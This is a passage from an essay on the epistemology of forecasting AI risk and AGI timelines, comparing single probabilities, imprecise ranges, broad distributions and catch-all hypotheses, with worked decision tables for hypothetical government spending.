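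These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would largely cancel out of the comparison, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. If all the questions were about events with a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Researchers could in principle run such a test, so they could detect exaggeration of small risks, which Narayanan and Kapoor say is undetectable. Their better point is that skill at forecasting other rare events might not carry over to AI.

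They also give reasons to expect the published figures to be too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, adds a statistical reason, the optimizer's curse. If someone roughly estimates ten equally serious dangers and ranks them, the top one will probably be there because its estimate was too high. The error grows with the uncertainty of the estimates.

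An exaggerated probability matters because, when billions of lives are at stake, even a 1% risk seems to justify drastic measures, so a modest-sounding number is enough to argue for them. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* objects to writers who assign such a number to an implausible claim without substantial new evidence, then rely on the size of the stakes to make their case.

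A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, but that is hard to justify if, as they argue, the risk can't be estimated. They answer the worry that they ignore underestimates by saying that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That principle is reasonable for ordinary regulation but less convincing here, because a government that leaves a dangerous technology alone also exposes people to something they did not agree to.

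Another reader argued that even a better estimate of the risk would not tell policymakers what they need to know, which is how much a policy would change it. For an asteroid, the obvious baseline is the chance of impact if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable anyway, as part of making a product people will buy.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

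A person who thinks a single number would be too precise can still reason with a range of probabilities. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste, such as 54%, seems arbitrary, and no amount of computing power would make it less so. Many philosophers conclude that one should hold a range instead, for instance from 10% to 80%. Isaac Levi, one of the best known of them, argued that such evidence does not justify a precise judgement.

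The formal theory of imprecise probability represents a person's beliefs as a set of probability distributions. When new evidence arrives, the person updates every distribution in the set by Bayes's rule (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Imprecise Probabilities*). Someone who in 1956 could not choose between the doubter, the optimist and everyone in between would have given AGI a 1% to 17% chance of arriving within ten years. After 70 years without AGI, they would now give it a 0.9% to 7.8% chance of arriving in the next ten. The evidence has narrowed the range, and the remaining width shows how much is still uncertain.

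*Should you go with your best guess?* defends this approach and pairs it with a decision rule called maximality, under which one action is preferable to another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set. Suppose a government can spend $2 billion now to prevent a $100 billion loss if AGI arrives within ten years. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of AGI in that period is above 2%. The range of 0.9% to 7.8% includes values on both sides of 2%, so the rule permits either choice.

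Having no view on which of two choices is better is different from thinking that they are equally good. The essay's example is whether a pause in AI development would make a catastrophe less likely. Nearly 34,000 people had signed an open letter calling for a pause. Someone who thought a pause was exactly as likely to help as to harm should be swayed if the number rose to 40,000, because any extra evidence breaks a tie. Someone who can't weigh up the arguments can take the new signatures into account and still have no view.

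One objection is that a range replaces one arbitrary number with two. The essay concedes that its endpoints are arbitrary, but argues that a range is still less arbitrary than a single figure. A harder objection, which *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* traces to the philosophers Roger White and Aron Vallinder, is that a person with a wide enough set of priors can never learn, because however long the record is, the set will include some prior that it barely changes. If the set for AGI contained every consistent prior, the range would run from nearly 0 to nearly 100% whether the record covered 70 years or 700.

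Bradley (2022) argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that many sets of priors avoid this problem. The range from the doubter to the optimist does, because every prior in that range has one virtual success and so responds to failure. But someone had to decide to leave out the stubborn priors on grounds other than the evidence.

### One number and a broad distribution

Elga argues that using ranges of probabilities leads to bad decisions. He imagines offering someone two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, one right after the other.

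| | Rain | No rain | Worth taking if the chance of rain is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 | Below 60% |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 | Above 40% |

Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5. Anyone with a single probability will take at least one of them, because every number is below 60% or above 40%. Someone whose range is 10% to 80% may refuse bet A, since the chance of rain might be 80%, and then refuse bet B, since it might be 10%. They would then have turned down a certain $5, even though they knew in advance that they would be offered both bets. Elga considers betting as if the probability were the midpoint of the range, 45%. That works, but if someone's evidence is too vague to justify an exact probability, it doesn't justify betting as if they had one either.

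Levi accepted that a rational person might refuse both bets. A more appealing reply is to choose between whole plans. Taking both bets beats refusing both by $5 under every probability in the range, so maximality rules out refusing both. The drawback is that someone who has refused bet A must then take bet B, even though nothing about the weather has changed.

The dispute is partly about how much precision to ask for. In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton imagines a friend who says that the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.50496847. Almost everyone would find this silly, which Clifton takes as a sign that they already accept some imprecision. One reader replied that it would be hard to find a real decision that depends on the extra digits, so rounding to 0.5 does no harm. That is true of the weather, but plausible probabilities for AGI differ by a factor of eight.

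Defenders of single numbers can answer that people have to choose anyway. A government acts as if the chance were above 2% if it spends the $2 billion and below 2% if it doesn't, so it may as well work out its best estimate and apply it consistently. If it thought in 1956 that the doubter and the optimist were equally likely to be right, 70 years without AGI should have raised its confidence in the doubter to 69%. Averaging the two forecasts with those weights gives a 3.0% chance of AGI in the next ten years, so the government should spend the money.

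But the conclusion depends on the starting weights. If the government had been 90% confident in the doubter in 1956, its average would now be 1.2% and it should keep the money. The defenders' best reply is that writing down the number exposes this dependence, so other people can argue about it. A government that only says it is uncertain may have relied on a similar weighting without noticing.

Ord's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) shows how much ignorance an ordinary probability distribution can express. He forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance that such AI arrives between 3 and 100 years after the paper's publication. He argues that everyone's forecast should have roughly this shape, because well-informed people disagree so much and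 most of them are very uncertain themselves.

Even Kokotajlo, known for expecting AGI early, had a broad forecast. He thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that this would happen by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would happen after 2050. Ord thinks that a policymaker who heard "four years" would take it to mean three to five, and would be better informed by hearing that such AI could arrive next year or be six presidential terms away.

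Even a distribution spread over a century assigns precise probabilities. Ord's gives about a one in five chance of transformative AI in the next five years, and a defender of ranges will ask why it isn't one in ten or one in three. The distribution's width reflects Ord's uncertainty about the date, but not how firmly he holds the one in five. He can reply that he needs only the one in five to make a single decision. How firmly he holds it matters when choosing whether to pay for more research before deciding.

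*Should you go with your best guess?* also considers the argument that forecasters who give exact numbers do much better than chance, even on confusing questions in world politics. It accepts that the precision of these forecasts is informative. But their record covers questions that were soon resolved, and doesn't show how many digits would be informative in a forecast about a world with AGI.

### Possibilities missing from the list

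People who prefer single numbers and people who prefer ranges both divide their confidence among possibilities they have already thought of. The worst failures happen when the event that occurs wasn't on the list. For example, early industrialists comparing ways to power their factories left out the risk of changing the climate because they had no idea of it, not because they judged it small. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, call being unaware of some possibilities limited awareness, and philosophers call the discovery of a new possibility awareness growth.

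Bayes's rule can't handle such a discovery by itself, because it multiplies a prior, and a possibility nobody has considered doesn't have one. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) gives the example of someone who receives a wrapped book and thinks it could be a novel or a collection of poems, because they have never heard of short stories. Suppose they give the novel 60% and the poems 40%. If a friend then mentions that short stories exist, and they give that possibility 20%, they have to take the 20% from the novel, the poems or both.

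| | Novel | Poems | Short stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 40% | Not considered |
| Rebuilt by shrinking both in proportion | 48% | 32% | 20% |
| Rebuilt by taking it all from the novel | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Some philosophers recommend shrinking the old probabilities by the same proportion, so that the novel stays one and a half times as likely as the poems. But suppose the person favoured the novel only because the giver likes prose. Short stories are prose too, so that reason supports both, and the new 20% should come out of the novel's probability. Both new sets of probabilities are consistent, so the person has to go back to their reasons to choose between them.

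As a precaution, forecasters can reserve some probability from the start for "none of the above", which the philosopher Abner Shimony called the catch-all hypothesis. Cotra similarly held back 10% in her biological anchors model. John Earman, another philosopher of science, observed that people constantly come up with new possibilities in conversations, idle speculation and even dreams, so forecasters will almost certainly need this reserve.

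The catch-all hypothesis, that something nobody has thought of is true, makes no predictions, so nobody can calculate how probable the evidence would be under it. Bayes's rule needs that number because it divides by the overall probability of the evidence. Comparing two named hypotheses doesn't require it, so the 70 years without AGI favour the doubter over the optimist by a factor of 2.3, whatever else might be true. But the 0.9% and the 7.8% are right only if the list of possibilities is complete.

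Philosophers disagree about how serious this problem is. Wesley Salmon thought the catch-all's probability was intractable and that scientists should compare the theories they have. de Canson defends the catch-all, and describes awareness growth as learning to tell apart possibilities that one had lumped together. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can have in mind all the other ways the world might be. They allow a more modest catch-all for things a person suspects they have missed, and point out that people handle vague possibilities all the time. For example, a cyclist deciding whether to ride to work can allow for "some unusual road incident" without thinking of a specific one, such as a flock of magpies.

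They apply this to solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policymaker might think it better than doing nothing in every outcome they can describe, and still decide against it. Suppose they assign those outcomes a combined probability of 90% and an average benefit of 10 units, and leave 10% for effects that nobody has thought of. The plan has a positive expected value only if the unknown effects do less than 90 units of harm on average. The policymaker can't list these effects, but can look at how often earlier large interventions in nature had bad surprises. This base rate may be the only number available.

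### Experience and the armchair

Some critics think forecasters shouldn't draw up such lists by reasoning alone. They follow the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that people learn what causes what only through experience. On this view, Davidson's isolated forecaster has discarded the evidence that matters, and a long argument about what a superintelligent machine would do is no better, because nobody has observed such a machine. History also seems to support the critics, since no blacksmith in 1450 could have predicted the semiconductor.

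The complaint is a good reason to prefer tests of real AI systems to long chains of argument and to make forecasts less confident, but it doesn't justify putting the probability near zero. A blacksmith who concluded that the world would stay much the same would have been wrong too. Experience with the parts of a new event can also inform a forecast of it, as in the earlier example of the meteor strike.

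Consistency also limits how low a cautious empiricist's probability can be. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that experiments over the next decade will justify giving an AI catastrophe a probability of at least 5%. Their probability today must then be at least 10% of 5%, or 0.5%. They can't say that the important evidence hasn't arrived yet and also put the risk at one in 10,000. Calculating this limit still requires an estimate of what the experiments might show, and for now that estimate has to come from armchair reasoning.

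### Deciding now

A government has to decide before these arguments are settled. Suppose it is considering three programmes, each of which would prevent the $100 billion loss if AGI arrives within ten years and do nothing otherwise.

| Cost of the programme | Doubter (0.9%) | Optimist (7.8%) | Average of the two (3.0%) | Range with maximality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
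| $2 billion | No | Yes | Yes | Either |
| $10 billion | No | No | No | No |

The choice between a number and a range affects only the middle row. A government that uses ranges has to decide that case on other grounds, and *Should you go with your best guess?* suggests moral considerations that don't depend on distant consequences, such as a duty to deal with current harms. The paper also warns that more research may not help. If the answer depends on several unknowns and researchers can settle only some of them, the range may still straddle 2%.

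Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the whole table and ask what each programme would achieve if the risk were negligible. A programme that also prepared workers for ordinary economic disruption might pass that test. They accept forecasts of nearer milestones, such as AI's effect on jobs, because people can check them, but they warn that making a question checkable can strip it of its meaning. When they wrote, Metaculus gave a 96% chance of human-machine intelligence parity before 2040. The question defined parity by scores on graduate exams, so they agreed with the figure but thought it was of little use to governments.

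Ord argues that a broad forecast rules out two common mistakes. A minister might pick whichever date is convenient because experts consider it possible, like a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year. Or the minister might wait for the uncertainty to clear up, which will probably happen too late to prepare. Ord wants governments to do more to hedge against an early arrival, when AI would be less regulated and fewer people would be working on its safety. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting slower projects. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and a one in five chance that transformative AI comes first reduces its expected value by only a fifth.

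Neither the doubter nor the optimist supports the $10 billion programme today, but they could also decide now what would change their minds. The programme becomes worthwhile when the chance of AGI within ten years passes 10%. To reach that, the doubter would need to see something about 12 times as probable if AGI is that close as if it isn't, while the optimist would need a factor of only 1.3. If they can name an event in advance and agree that its factor is about 12 or more, they can commit to supporting the programme if that event happens, without first agreeing on a probability of AGI.
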